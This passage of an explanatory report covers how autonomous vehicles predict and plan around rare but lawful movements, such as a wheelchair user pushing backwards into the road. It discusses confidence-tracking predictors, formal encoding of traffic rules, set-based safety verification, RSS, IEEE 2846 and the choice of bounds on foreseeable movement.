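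Fisac and colleagues kept the formula but interpreted β as a measure of how well the model explains this person at this moment. If she departs from the prediction, the robot lowers its confidence in the model and widens its forecast, without having to conclude that she is behaving irrationally.

Suppose a person chooses between two actions, one of which serves the assumed goal better by one unit of Q. The model gives the worse action a probability of about one in 22,000 at β = 10, and 49% at β = 0.05. If the robot initially treats these two values of β as equally likely and the person takes the worse action, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of β = 10 from a half to less than one in 10,000. The forecast for her next step then becomes almost an even split between the two actions. Single steps usually differ by much less than a full unit, so in practice this change takes several observations.

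The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone that adjusted its confidence, β, almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people headed for a destination the model did not include, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adjusting one was several seconds faster. The planner uses the risk at a plan's worst single moment to approximate the risk of the whole plan. This tends to underestimate the risk, so the safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The test was also limited because the recorded walkers could not react to the drone.

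Tracking confidence in a predictor has also worked in a driving scenario. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car approaches a junction at 21 m/s (47 mph) as another car starts a U-turn from rest. A learned predictor wrongly forecasts that the other car will stay still or move slowly. With confidence tracking, the approaching car detects the conflict 52 metres before the stop line and stops safely. Without it, the car detects the conflict at 10 metres, brakes as hard as it can and collides.

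This method helps the wheelchair user most when she is visible from a distance, because confidence falls only after she does something the model did not predict. In one second she moves half a metre, while a car at 20 mph covers nearly nine. The method gives her room but does not work out how she travels. Fisac and colleagues describe updating the model's assumptions about a person's goals alongside its confidence, which would let the forecast narrow again if backward travel were among the possibilities.

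### Large models and rare driving scenes

Large vision-language models, trained on enormous collections of text and images, may already contain the missing reasons. Their training data probably includes descriptions of people who push wheelchairs with their feet, even if no driving dataset includes an example, but that knowledge may or may not improve driving.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) released 4,021 segments of rare driving scenes from Waymo's records. In one trial of the paper's method, automatic searches of 6.4 million miles of driving picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. The search rules for cyclists selected riders losing control and groups of riders, so a lone cyclist riding competently in the middle of the lane would have met neither rule.

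Human raters scored three possible paths for the car in each scene on a scale up to 10. A planner receives the score of the path it matches, with deductions for straying from it and a minimum of 4. Among the planners that Xu and colleagues compared in detail, a language model called Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. A lightweight network that used only the three front cameras scored 7.543. Two other language-model planners scored 7.736 and 7.556, and two planners that refine random noise into a path scored 7.717 and 7.779, so large models were not reliably better. Poutine's developers had also used the raters' score as its training reward, which may explain some of its lead.

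The entries ranked differently when measured by their average distance from the path the car actually drove. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest, but the raters scored it well below most of the others.

Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models' understanding of a scene separately from their ability to predict motion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no extra training on driving, answered 72.9% of multiple-choice questions about motion correctly. When it had to predict the positions of other road users over the next five seconds, its mean error was 38 metres, and none of its forecasts was within one metre on average. An error that large suggests that the model has trouble locating objects in space, as well as judging what they will do. Extra training on the rare scenes raised the multiple-choice score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 74.9% to 92.5%, but only 0.2% of its forecasts came within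 a metre. Such a model might correctly answer that the woman is pushing herself backwards and still predict her position wrongly by several metres.

Explanations helped more when the researchers used them to train a planner. Adding descriptions of where things were, why the driver acted and what would have happened otherwise raised the planner's score from 64.98 to 73.09. That score gives the most weight to similarity to the recorded driver, and the other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so it measures safety around someone who behaves unusually imperfectly.

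Making a planner write out its reasoning while driving brought no such gain. A version that did so scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per decision, while a comparable version that did not scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. A car at 20 mph travels about 13 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds, and the woman coming out from behind the van was only 8 metres away.

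## Writing obligations that do not depend on frequency

Even if a predictor gives a rare movement its correct probability, the planner still needs a rule for responding to it. Developers can write that rule as a trade-off, in which other goals always outweigh a rare enough movement, or as an obligation that applies however rare the movement is.

### Two instructions

Suppose a car is about to pass the parked van, and the chance that the woman pushes herself out in front of the car is 0.0001. Suppose also that, in invented units, the harm of hitting her is 1,000 and the harm of slowing down is 0.2.

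One instruction is to choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, which for a plan π is

cost(π) + the sum over all behaviours b of P(b) × harm(π, b).

If the car keeps its speed, the expected harm on a single pass is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. The burden of slowing is 0.2, so under the Hand formula the car does not slow.

The other instruction is to choose the cheapest plan among those for which

harm(π, b) = 0 for every permitted behaviour b.

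People are permitted to push a wheelchair into the road to get past a blocked pavement, so this car slows for them without taking the figure of 0.0001 into account.

Over 10,000 such passes, the first car saves 2,000 in delay and can expect to hit one person, a harm of 1,000. This is a net gain, but the passengers receive the benefit and somebody in a wheelchair bears the harm. The car ignores any behaviour whose probability is below the delay from slowing divided by the harm of a collision, which here is 0.0002. Raising the harm assigned to a collision to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.00002, but the car still ignores anything rarer. The probability is also the number that a learned predictor is most likely to get wrong. If the true figure is a little over twice the estimate, the car should have slowed. If the predictor has omitted the path altogether, the probability is zero and no finite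 weight on injury will make the car slow.

The second instruction has the opposite fault, because it treats a one-in-10,000 chance the same as a one-in-a-billion chance. Cars that followed it literally would crawl past every parked vehicle, so engineers use traffic rules and physical limits, such as a top walking speed, to restrict the behaviours it covers. How well the obligation works therefore depends on those rules and limits.

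### From a sentence of law to a formula

Software can check a plan against a rule only if the rule is exact. Most researchers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", which *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) defines formally. A common notation is G φ for "φ holds at every moment" and F φ for "φ holds at some moment".

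*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) translates a rule from the German road traffic regulations that generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The translation follows.

1. Find the condition under which the rule applies. Here it is that some vehicle o is ahead of the car, written ahead(o).
2. Replace "far enough" with a distance. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at a, and the vehicle ahead travels at w and can brake at b, the distance is d = v × t + v² ÷ 2a − w² ÷ 2b.
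3. Join the two with "if … then": ahead(o) → gap(o) > d.
4. Require this at every moment: G(ahead(o) → gap(o) > d).

With both vehicles at 10 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds, and braking of 6 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, d is 5 + 8.3 − 6.3, or about 7 metres. If a planned gap shrinks to 6 metres for a tenth of a second, the formula is false and the plan fails. The formula contains no probabilities, so this is true even if the vehicle ahead rarely brakes suddenly.

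The translation also leaves out the regulation's word "generally", which the formula cannot express. It adds a figure for how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, which somebody had to choose because the regulation does not give one.

### Permissions as exceptions

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, tells pedestrians to keep off the roadway where there is a usable pavement. For a pedestrian p, a simplified version is

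G(in_road(p) → on_crossing(p) or no_usable_pavement(p)).

The last term expresses the wheelchair user's permission as an exception to a prohibition. Without it, she would count as breaking the rule as soon as she left the kerb.

Permissions can also have their own wording. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute, in which "can" means "has the permission to". In the paper's simulation, monitoring programs log possible violations, and other programs then decide whether an exception applied. That order works for penalties, but a car predicting where somebody may go has to account for exceptions before it makes the prediction.

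Exceptions about other people are easy to leave out, sometimes for good reasons. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, turned the Highway Code into 313 coded rules. Given a car's situation and intentions, their program returns the actions that apply, each labelled "must" or "should". They reasonably omitted Rule 37, which covers powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters, because the program advises a car about its own conduct. But a developer who reused the 313 rules to predict other people's behaviour would be missing that rule.

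Encoding a complete traffic code takes a lot of work, and researchers often begin with a subset such as motorway driving, according to Manas, Keser and Knoll's *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). The work also has to be repeated, because obligations vary with the situation and the jurisdiction. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using language models to derive the requirements for each traffic scenario directly from legislation. This could save much of the labour, but a lawyer would still need to check that the requirements included the law's exceptions.

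### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a car approached a German junction at 7.7 m/s, too close to the vehicle in front. It could restore the legal gap only by braking hard, but another rule forbade abrupt braking without a reason. None of the proposed manoeuvres satisfied both rules, so the system fell back on an emergency stop.

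A rulebook deals with such conflicts by ranking the rules. Manas and colleagues give the example of ranking collision avoidance above staying in the centre of the lane. The planner compares plans on the highest-ranked rule first, and uses lower rules only to choose between plans that do equally well on the higher ones.

Suppose the woman is travelling along the road ahead, and the car may not cross the centre line. The car can squeeze past her within its lane, cross the line to give her room, or wait behind her. If the designer's rulebook ranks giving pedestrians room above staying within the line, and staying within the line above making progress, the car waits, however long the delay. Under a weighted sum of penalties, a long enough delay would outweigh her safety margin.

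*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) arranges ten rules in tiers and has each car prefer the action that satisfies the most rules in the highest tiers. Each car also keeps enough distance to brake to a stop at any time. The paper's proof that no collisions will occur assumes that every agent on the road is a car following the same protocol, so it does not extend to a street with pedestrians.

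A ranking also cannot protect somebody whose movement is excluded from the car's predictions. If those predictions always keep the woman on the pavement, no rule about giving her room applies until she is in the road.

### Every position a person could reach

Set-based prediction avoids choosing between likely and unlikely paths. It computes every position that a person could reach under stated assumptions. The version for pedestrians by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, begins with a person's measured position and velocity, widened to allow for measurement error. Assuming a maximum speed and acceleration, the software works out the area D(t) that the person could occupy at time t. It then removes the places where the traffic rules forbid the person to be. If L(t) is the area that the rules leave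 open, the prediction is

O(t) = D(t) ∩ L(t),

where ∩ means the part that two areas share. Let E(t) be the area that the car itself would occupy under its plan. The plan passes if

E(t) ∩ Oᵢ(t) = ∅ for every person i and every time t from 0 to T,

where ∅ means that nothing is shared and T is the end of the plan. Exact areas are generally impossible to compute, so the software uses slightly larger ones that are certain to contain them.

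The physical part of this model works well for the woman in the wheelchair. It treats a pedestrian as a disc that can accelerate in any direction, so the way she faces doesn't matter. D(t) includes backward as well as forward movement, even if nobody has ever been recorded travelling like this. Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017) used a similar physical model for mobile robots among pedestrians and found that the robots needed to stop less often than with cruder safety zones.

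A plan that is clear for three seconds might still lead to an unavoidable crash in the fourth. To prevent this, every plan has to end with the car stationary or in another state it can safely maintain. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes how to do this. The car sets off with a fail-safe manoeuvre already checked. In each planning cycle, the software proposes a short stretch of driving followed by a new fail-safe manoeuvre, and checks the two together. If they pass, the car drives the short stretch; otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre approved in the previous cycle. The car therefore always has a way to stop that was safe under the assumptions.

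The resulting guarantee is called legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the car never causing an accident, even though others may do anything the traffic rules allow. This is close to the principle of trust, since the car relies on people to act lawfully but not typically. Crashes can still happen. The news site Inverse pointed out that the guarantee does not cover a driver who deliberately rams the car.

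### A worked case

A car is travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph). It starts braking after 0.5 seconds and then slows at 6 m/s². It covers 5 metres before braking and 10² ÷ (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres while braking, so it stops after about 2.2 seconds and 13.3 metres. A person is standing 12 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the strip of road the car will cover. For simplicity, we ignore the person's width and assume they reach full speed at once.

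If the person's top speed in the model is 1 m/s, they need at least 3 seconds to reach the car's path. The car has stopped by then, so the plan passes. The car's front is 1.3 metres beyond the point where the person would step out, but the car would be stationary if the person walked into it.

If the assumed top speed is 2 m/s, the plan fails. The person could be in the path after 1.5 seconds. By then the car has travelled 5 metres during the delay and 7 while braking, so it reaches the same point still moving at 4 m/s.

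The car could pass the second check by slowing to 8 m/s beforehand. It would then need 1.8 seconds and 9.3 metres to stop. In that time, a person walking at 2 m/s, even diagonally towards the car, could not reach its path closer than about 9.9 metres ahead.

The street and the person are the same in both checks, and the plan changed from safe to unsafe because someone entered a different top speed.

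### What the tests showed

Pek and colleagues' method is a safety layer that checks the plans of any driving software. They tested it on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The simulated car carried out only safe plans, even when the planning software ignored other road users. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), adds more than a hundred tests with a BMW and reports that the method did not make the car overly cautious in recorded traffic. These results are good evidence that the layer catches bad plans, but weaker evidence about how it handles unusual behaviour, because recorded traffic consists mostly of ordinary behaviour.

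Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, put the prediction software into real cars. In a car park in November 2018, a BMW received plans that ignored pedestrians. The car, travelling at only 2 m/s, stopped for a man blocking its way and moved off after he had walked away.

The following March, the researchers drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times on public roads. The software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users, presumably counting the same ones repeatedly. Each planning cycle took about 10 milliseconds, so speed is no obstacle. The researchers lacked approval to let the system steer, so they computed the car's plans afterwards. They found collision-free plans in all but a few situations, but because the car never followed these plans, the test could not show how other road users would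 react to them.

People the car cannot see need separate treatment. Orzechowski and colleagues place an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the car's view from which a real one could emerge, and assume it could be travelling at any speed up to a realistic maximum, such as 110% of the limit. They leave out hidden lanes whose traffic would have to give way, and they tried the method in three simulated scenarios. Koschi and Althoff extended the idea to cyclists and pedestrians, assuming that a hidden pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. At one simulated junction, their software added three hidden vehicles, two hidden cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

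SanDRA, Lin and colleagues' system, applies the same kind of check to a language model. The model proposes a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as slowing down and staying in lane. The software turns each one into a formula φ and, if required, joins it to the formulas for the traffic rules. It then computes the set Rₖ(φ) of states that the car could reach at each time step k while satisfying φ and avoiding everyone else. The manoeuvre passes if

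Rₖ(φ) ≠ ∅ for every step k,

meaning that the car always has at least one option left. The car uses the first manoeuvre on the list that passes, or a fail-safe one if none does.

Lin and colleagues compared four versions with DiLu, an earlier system based on a language model, on a simulated motorway. They did 30 runs in each of three settings, which differed in number of lanes and traffic density.

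| System | Runs without a collision, by setting | Time steps spent on fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3%, 53.3%, 76.7% | Not applicable |
| SanDRA, likeliest paths, rules unchecked | 83.3%, 73.3%, 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, likeliest paths, rules checked | 100%, 96.7%, 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, all reachable positions, rules unchecked | 100%, 100%, 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, all reachable positions, rules checked | 100%, 100%, 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

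The second and fourth rows give the clearest comparison. When neither system checked the traffic rules, the one that planned for each vehicle's likeliest path crashed in about a fifth of its runs. The one that planned for every reachable position never crashed, and used emergency braking about as often. Checking the traffic rules as well reduced the distance covered in the lightest traffic from 113.6 to 85.6 metres, largely because most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead.

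In a separate test on recorded city traffic, putting the rules in the language model's instructions made it only slightly better at proposing safe manoeuvres. Lin and colleagues concluded that the rules should go in the check instead. The check took 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to propose the manoeuvres. The motorway simulation contained only vehicles, so the perfect scores don't show how the system would handle pedestrians or cyclists.

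### When the exception is missing

Proofs of this kind cover every case in the model, which road testing cannot do. But Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) judged in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that the models used in formal proofs match reality less well than simulations or road tests do. For people who behave in permitted but rare ways, the most dangerous mismatch is a permission that nobody encoded in the model.

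Koschi and Althoff write that their prediction contains all lawful behaviour even if they do not model every traffic rule. This is true of prohibitions. If a developer forgets one, the software removes too little from the predicted area and the car is too cautious. This happened in their road tests, where the software had no information about right of way. It allowed for an oncoming car turning across the test car's lane and could not find a safe plan.

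Forgetting a permission has the opposite effect. The software removes places where somebody may lawfully be, and the car treats them as free. If L is the area that the law allows and L′ is the area that the encoded rules allow, the guarantee holds only if L′ contains all of L. Extra area in L′ delays the car, but missing area can lead to a death. The proof remains valid even when area is missing, because it is a proof about L′.

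This can happen even when researchers know about the exception, as they did with the pedestrian model. Koschi and colleagues include a rule that a pedestrian may enter the edge of the roadway if there is no usable pavement, and they encode that edge as a strip one metre wide. But their software adds the strip once the person is already in the road, without checking whether the pavement is usable.

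The woman at the kerb is moving at 0.5 m/s. While she is on the pavement, the software assumes that she will stay there unless she is too close to the edge to stop, which at her speed means within about 20 centimetres. The one-metre strip appears only when her chair crosses the kerb, although the blocked pavement was visible long before. If the car's path begins half a metre from the kerb, she will reach it one second after crossing, but a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 2.2 seconds to stop.

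The model can fail again once she is in the road. Suppose she is travelling along it 1.5 metres from the kerb to get round the van. She is outside the strip, so the software classifies her as crossing and adds a corridor two metres wide, running straight across the road and centred on her. In three seconds she will have moved 1.5 metres along the road and out of the corridor, so the car's prediction for that moment does not include her position. The software corrects itself as it takes new measurements, but each new three-second forecast has the same error.

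The published tests could not have revealed this. Koschi and colleagues compared their predictions with the movements of 400 pedestrians, and the predictions contained every recorded movement. But all the pedestrians were walking, and the comparison covered only the physical part of the model, D(t), without the traffic rules.

In Great Britain the prohibition itself would be wrong, because the Highway Code only advises pedestrians to use the pavement. A developer who moved the model from Munich to Manchester without changing L(t) would exclude lawful behaviour by all pedestrians.

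One remedy is to drop the rules about where pedestrians may go and keep only the physical limits on their movement. This works well at walking pace in a car park but would be impractical on a street. The car would have to slow for almost anyone on a narrow pavement beside it, because a person moving at 2 m/s can cover more than four metres in the 2.2 seconds the car needs to stop from 10 m/s.

A better remedy is to reverse the default, so that the software would remove the roadway from its prediction of where a person might go only if it had positive evidence that the pavement was usable. A van across the pavement would then restore the permission for everybody approaching it. The pavement must be usable by that particular person, as in the Texas statute, because a step that a walker barely notices can stop a wheelchair user. Koschi and colleagues already allow for adjustments like this,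 suggesting that a separate program could switch off the assumptions for a child playing beside the road.

### Undetected people and broken rules

The condition for a safe plan applies to every person i whom the software has detected, so a person it misses has no predicted area. The imaginary pedestrians do not help, because the software places them only at the edges of what the car can see. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone, but no detector in the published tests comes close to detecting every child in single images. A car can reduce the problem by treating any unidentified solid object as a possible pedestrian.

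The imaginary pedestrians also depend on the encoded rules. The software puts them where the edge of its view crosses a pavement or a pedestrian crossing, and designers can add other places, such as doors. The software does not put one in the roadway behind a van, even if someone is hidden there, unless the map lists the roadway as a place for pedestrians.

A wrong label can make a prediction rely on a rule that does not apply to the person. Koschi and Althoff's model assumes that vehicles, including bicycles, do not reverse, and by default drops this assumption only when the measured backward speed is more than 1 m/s. The woman moves backward at 0.5 m/s, so if the perception software labelled her a cyclist facing the way her body faces, the model would rule out the only way she travels.

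People also break rules. When someone's measured position or speed contradicts an assumption, the software drops or relaxes that assumption for that person and enlarges the prediction. The danger comes before the software detects the violation. In one of Koschi and colleagues' simulations, a pedestrian has just stepped onto a crossing against a red light. A car approaching at 13.8 m/s can avoid him only by swerving into the next lane, which may not be empty, but at 12.5 m/s it can still brake in time. If a collision is already unavoidable, Koschi and Althoff have the car switch to reducing the severity of the impact.

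The same mechanism handles the woman beside the van, since the software allows for her being on the roadway only after she has entered it. Legally, though, the principle of trust covers only the case of the pedestrian who ignores the red light, so a developer could defend a late reaction to him much more easily than one to her.

The software's records can hide that difference. In 31% of cases in the Munich road tests, the software dropped its assumption that a cyclist would stay where cyclists may ride. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations in their tests to measurement error or gaps in the car's model of its surroundings, such as a missing route for a cyclist. An engineer who read every logged violation as real would conclude that nearly a third of the cyclists were riding where they should not.

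## Setting the limits of foreseeable movement

In the stopping example, raising a pedestrian's assumed top speed from 1 to 2 m/s changed a plan from safe to unsafe. That speed is an assumption bound, a numerical limit on the movement that a safety model treats as foreseeable. Every such model needs one, because if a person 20 metres from the road could move at any speed, she could be in front of the car an instant later, and the only safe plan would be to stay parked. Whoever sets the bound therefore decides whose movements the car has to allow for.

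### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known model built on such bounds is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to express the duty of care mathematically. They reasoned that nobody could drive while allowing for the extreme worst case, so a careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do.

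Under RSS, a car travelling at speed v behind a vehicle travelling at speed w must leave a gap of at least

d = v × t + ½ × c × t² + (v + c × t)² ÷ 2a − w² ÷ 2b,

or no gap if the result is negative. Here t is the car's response time, c is the most it may accelerate during that time, a is the least braking it will then apply, and b is the hardest braking it expects from the vehicle ahead.

The gap is 9.1 metres when both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, c is 2 m/s², and the other figures are those used earlier for the German rule on following distances (0.5 seconds, 6 m/s² and 8 m/s²). The German rule gave about 7 metres because it did not allow for the car still speeding up when the vehicle ahead brakes.

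The bound b matters more at higher speeds. With both vehicles at 30 m/s (67 mph), the gap is 39 metres if b is 8 m/s² and 50 metres if b is 10 m/s². With no limit on b, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 95 metres. The car then has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

The Mobileye researchers proved that a car following these rules never hits another from behind, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of the model with theorem-proving software. But the proof fails if the vehicle ahead brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b. The researchers wanted regulators to set such values because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligation and permission, similarly calls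 its line between assertive and aggressive driving a social one.

RSS handles pedestrians by the same method with different numbers. If a pedestrian is standing still, the model allows for her setting off in a straight line in any direction, so it covers someone who travels backwards. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of 0.5 seconds and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. She covers 25 centimetres while speeding up to 1 m/s and another 25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away from her.

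This calculation assumes that she notices the car within half a second and stops for it. A woman with her back to the car or a deaf man looking the other way might not. If she kept going at 1 m/s, she would have moved about 2 metres by the time a car travelling at 10 m/s had stopped.

The model also gives priority to either the pedestrian or the car, depending on the type of road and any traffic lights. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. On some roads with a pavement, cars have priority and need not allow for somebody suddenly running out from the pavement. If a pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for that and the car hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS. English courts are stricter with drivers, at least near children. Under *O'Connor*, the driver's duty begins while the children are still on the pavement,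 and it depends on who is there as well as on the type of road.

### IEEE 2846

In April 2022 the IEEE, an engineering association, issued IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions that safety models make about other people's movement. It describes common situations, such as driving behind somebody or meeting a person who is crossing, and lists the properties of that movement that a model must set limits for in each. It does not require RSS or any other particular model.

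IEEE (2022) summarised the limits in an overview shortly before publication. They cover speed, acceleration and braking, both along the road and across it, as well as how quickly a person can change direction, how far they drift from side to side, and how long they take to respond. Which limits the model needs depends on the situation. If a pedestrian is ahead of the car and moving the same way, the model needs a limit only on how sharply she might slow down.

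The standard leaves the numbers to whoever applies it. The overview's entry for the speed of a pedestrian crossing the road is simply

v(t) ≤ v_max.

The overview found only two assumptions of this kind in existing regulations. One was a German rule that lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition sets no minimum rate and does not require the conduct to be lawful. The situations include people crossing against a red signal. The overview sorts road users into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and "other VRUs" (vulnerable road users), but does not specify which group includes powered wheelchairs.

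IEEE (2022) still lists the original standard as active, and IEEE has since added two documents. An amendment, 2846a, covers lane changes and additional types of road user, though its public description does not name those types. IEEE (2023) said the amendment would not prescribe how a car should behave when it meets these road users. The other document, 3321, recommends methods for choosing values and checking them. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), 3321 came out in April 2025 and the amendment in May 2026.

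Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Nvidia, vote in the group responsible for these documents. Regulators occasionally observe. No organisation of disabled people has a vote. This matters less for the list of properties than it would if the group began to set numerical values for them.

The standard also excludes errors of perception and prediction, according to the scope statement in *WG*, the IEEE working group's home page. A car could have a generous bound for wheelchairs and still apply the one for cyclists because its software had misclassified the woman as a cyclist.

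### Bounds taken from recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to supply the missing numbers. They knew of no earlier attempt to extract them from real traffic. They used a single dataset, UniD, recorded by drone above a university campus in Aachen, Germany. It contains almost three hours of weekday traffic, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

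The program treated each car in turn as the automated one and looked for four of the standard's situations around it. It then recorded how everyone else moved and used the most extreme value for each class of road user (pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicles) as the bound. Wheelchair users, people on scooters and children had no class of their own, so any who passed would have been counted in another class or left out.

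Some of the results are plausible. The fastest pedestrian crossing the road moved at 8.24 m/s (18 mph), which is a sprint, and the fastest cyclist at 13.13 m/s (29 mph). Others are implausible, such as the bound of 6.45 m/s² on a crossing pedestrian's acceleration, which is more than twice the estimate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt (3.09 m/s²). A tracking error seems the most likely explanation, since one bad measurement is enough to set a maximum.

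Small samples have the opposite effect. The program extracted a maximum sideways speed of zero from 73 cases of a cyclist beside a car. A car that used this bound would not allow for a cyclist next to it swerving towards it. The bound for a pedestrian travelling along the road ahead of a car comes from three people, and Certad and colleagues warn that it may not be representative. This is the bound that would apply to the wheelchair user once she has passed the van.

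The study has another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. In its 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car, no pedestrian moved towards the car at more than 0.22 m/s, whereas the woman comes out from the kerb at 0.5 m/s. But the study, like the standard, includes a case in this category only if the two paths never meet, and puts people who cross the road in a different category. The low figure therefore describes people who stayed on their own path, and when a car is passing somebody on the pavement, it is still uncertain whether she will stay on hers.

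### A group beyond the percentile

A developer who doesn't trust the maximum recorded speed might set the bound at a percentile instead, such as the speed that 99.9% of people do not exceed. This excludes most tracking errors, but it can also exclude the speeds of an entire group of people.

Powered wheelchairs show how to set a limit on foreseeable movement. *The Use of Invalid Carriages on Highways Regulations 1988* (1988) define a Class 3 wheelchair or scooter as one that can exceed 4 mph but cannot exceed 8 mph "on the level under its own power". The Highway Code gives the same 8 mph limit on the road, and a January 2026 guide from Wheels for Wellbeing (2026), a charity for disabled cyclists, still uses these classes. Eight miles per hour is 3.6 m/s, more than twice the average walking speed of 1.5 m/s (standard deviation 0.2) found in one laboratory study in IEEE's review of research.

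Suppose a developer records 100,000 people, of whom 99,900 walk and 100 drive Class 3 wheelchairs along the road at full speed. If walking speeds follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the fastest walker will move at about 2.4 m/s. All 100 wheelchair users are faster, so a bound of 2.4 m/s covers 99.9% of the people but none of the wheelchair users.

Raising the bound to the 99.99th percentile would include wheelchair users but exclude a group a tenth the size. A few hundred fast joggers in the recordings would also help wheelchair users by pushing the 99.9th percentile above 3.6 m/s, but their presence would be luck, and it would not help people whose movement is unlike any common kind. A better remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each group, which requires recordings with the wheelchairs labelled.

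### Frequency, capability or law

Percentiles and maxima are both based on observed behaviour. A developer could instead base the limit on what people are physically able to do, or on what the law allows. The choice makes a large difference, for example, to how far a person is assumed to be able to move in the 2.2 seconds a car needs to stop from 10 m/s.

| Assumed top speed | m/s | Distance in 2.2 seconds |
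|---|---|---|
| Average walker in the laboratory study | 1.5 | 3.3 m |
| Class 3 wheelchair at the pavement limit of 4 mph | 1.8 | 3.9 m |
| Hidden pedestrian in Koschi and Althoff's model | 2.0 | 4.4 m |
| Class 3 wheelchair on the road at 8 mph | 3.6 | 7.9 m |
| Fastest pedestrian crossing in Certad and colleagues' study | 8.2 | 18.1 m |
| Fastest runner in IEEE's review | 12.4 | 27.3 m |

Bounds based on observed frequency account for common rule-breaking. Many British drivers exceed the 30 mph limit, so a model built on the assumption that they obey it would often be wrong. Developers can also adjust these bounds to local habits. But as with percentiles, people who are doing nothing wrong can fall outside the bounds simply because there are few of them.

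Bounds based on physical capability apply equally to everyone, including people whose movements have never been recorded. But a car that had to allow for anyone in sight running at 12.4 m/s could hardly move in a town. Limiting acceleration as well makes the bound less extreme, since in 2.2 seconds a person who starts from rest and accelerates at Bolt's 3.09 m/s² covers 7.5 metres instead of 27. Even so, the car would have to slow for nearly everyone on the pavement.

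The strongest argument for legal bounds is that they follow permission directly. A Class 3 wheelchair gets the same allowance whether a town has one or a thousand. But the law seldom gives a number. It sets no top speed for walking or running, and the 1988 Regulations give none for a manual wheelchair. Even the 8 mph figure for Class 3 wheelchairs limits how manufacturers build them, and a heavy one may roll faster down a hill. Legal bounds also exclude speeding drivers. Even Orzechowski and colleagues' allowance of 110% of the limit comes to only 33 mph on a 30 mph road, which would not cover someone driving at 34 mph.

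No single method is good enough, but they fail in different cases, so a developer can combine them. The bound should be the higher of the speed people commonly reach and the speed the law permits. Where the law gives no figure and recordings are scarce, physical capability is the safer guide. Powered wheelchairs would require only modest extra caution. Their pavement limit of 4 mph (about 1.8 m/s) is below the 2 m/s that Koschi and Althoff assume for hidden pedestrians, so the car would need a higher bound mainly for wheelchairs on the road or leaving the kerb.

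### Two meanings of "foreseeable"

Read literally, IEEE's definition already includes the 100 wheelchair users, because a group that makes up 0.1% of the recordings has a measurable rate of occurrence. Even without recordings, a wheelchair travelling at 8 mph is credible, because British law defines a class of machine by that speed. A developer who discarded the top 0.1% would be treating these people as unforeseeable, contrary to the standard's wording.

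Courts use "foreseeable" differently. They decide whether a careful person would have thought of someone like Haley, one person in 500, and separately whether the risk justified the burden of a precaution.

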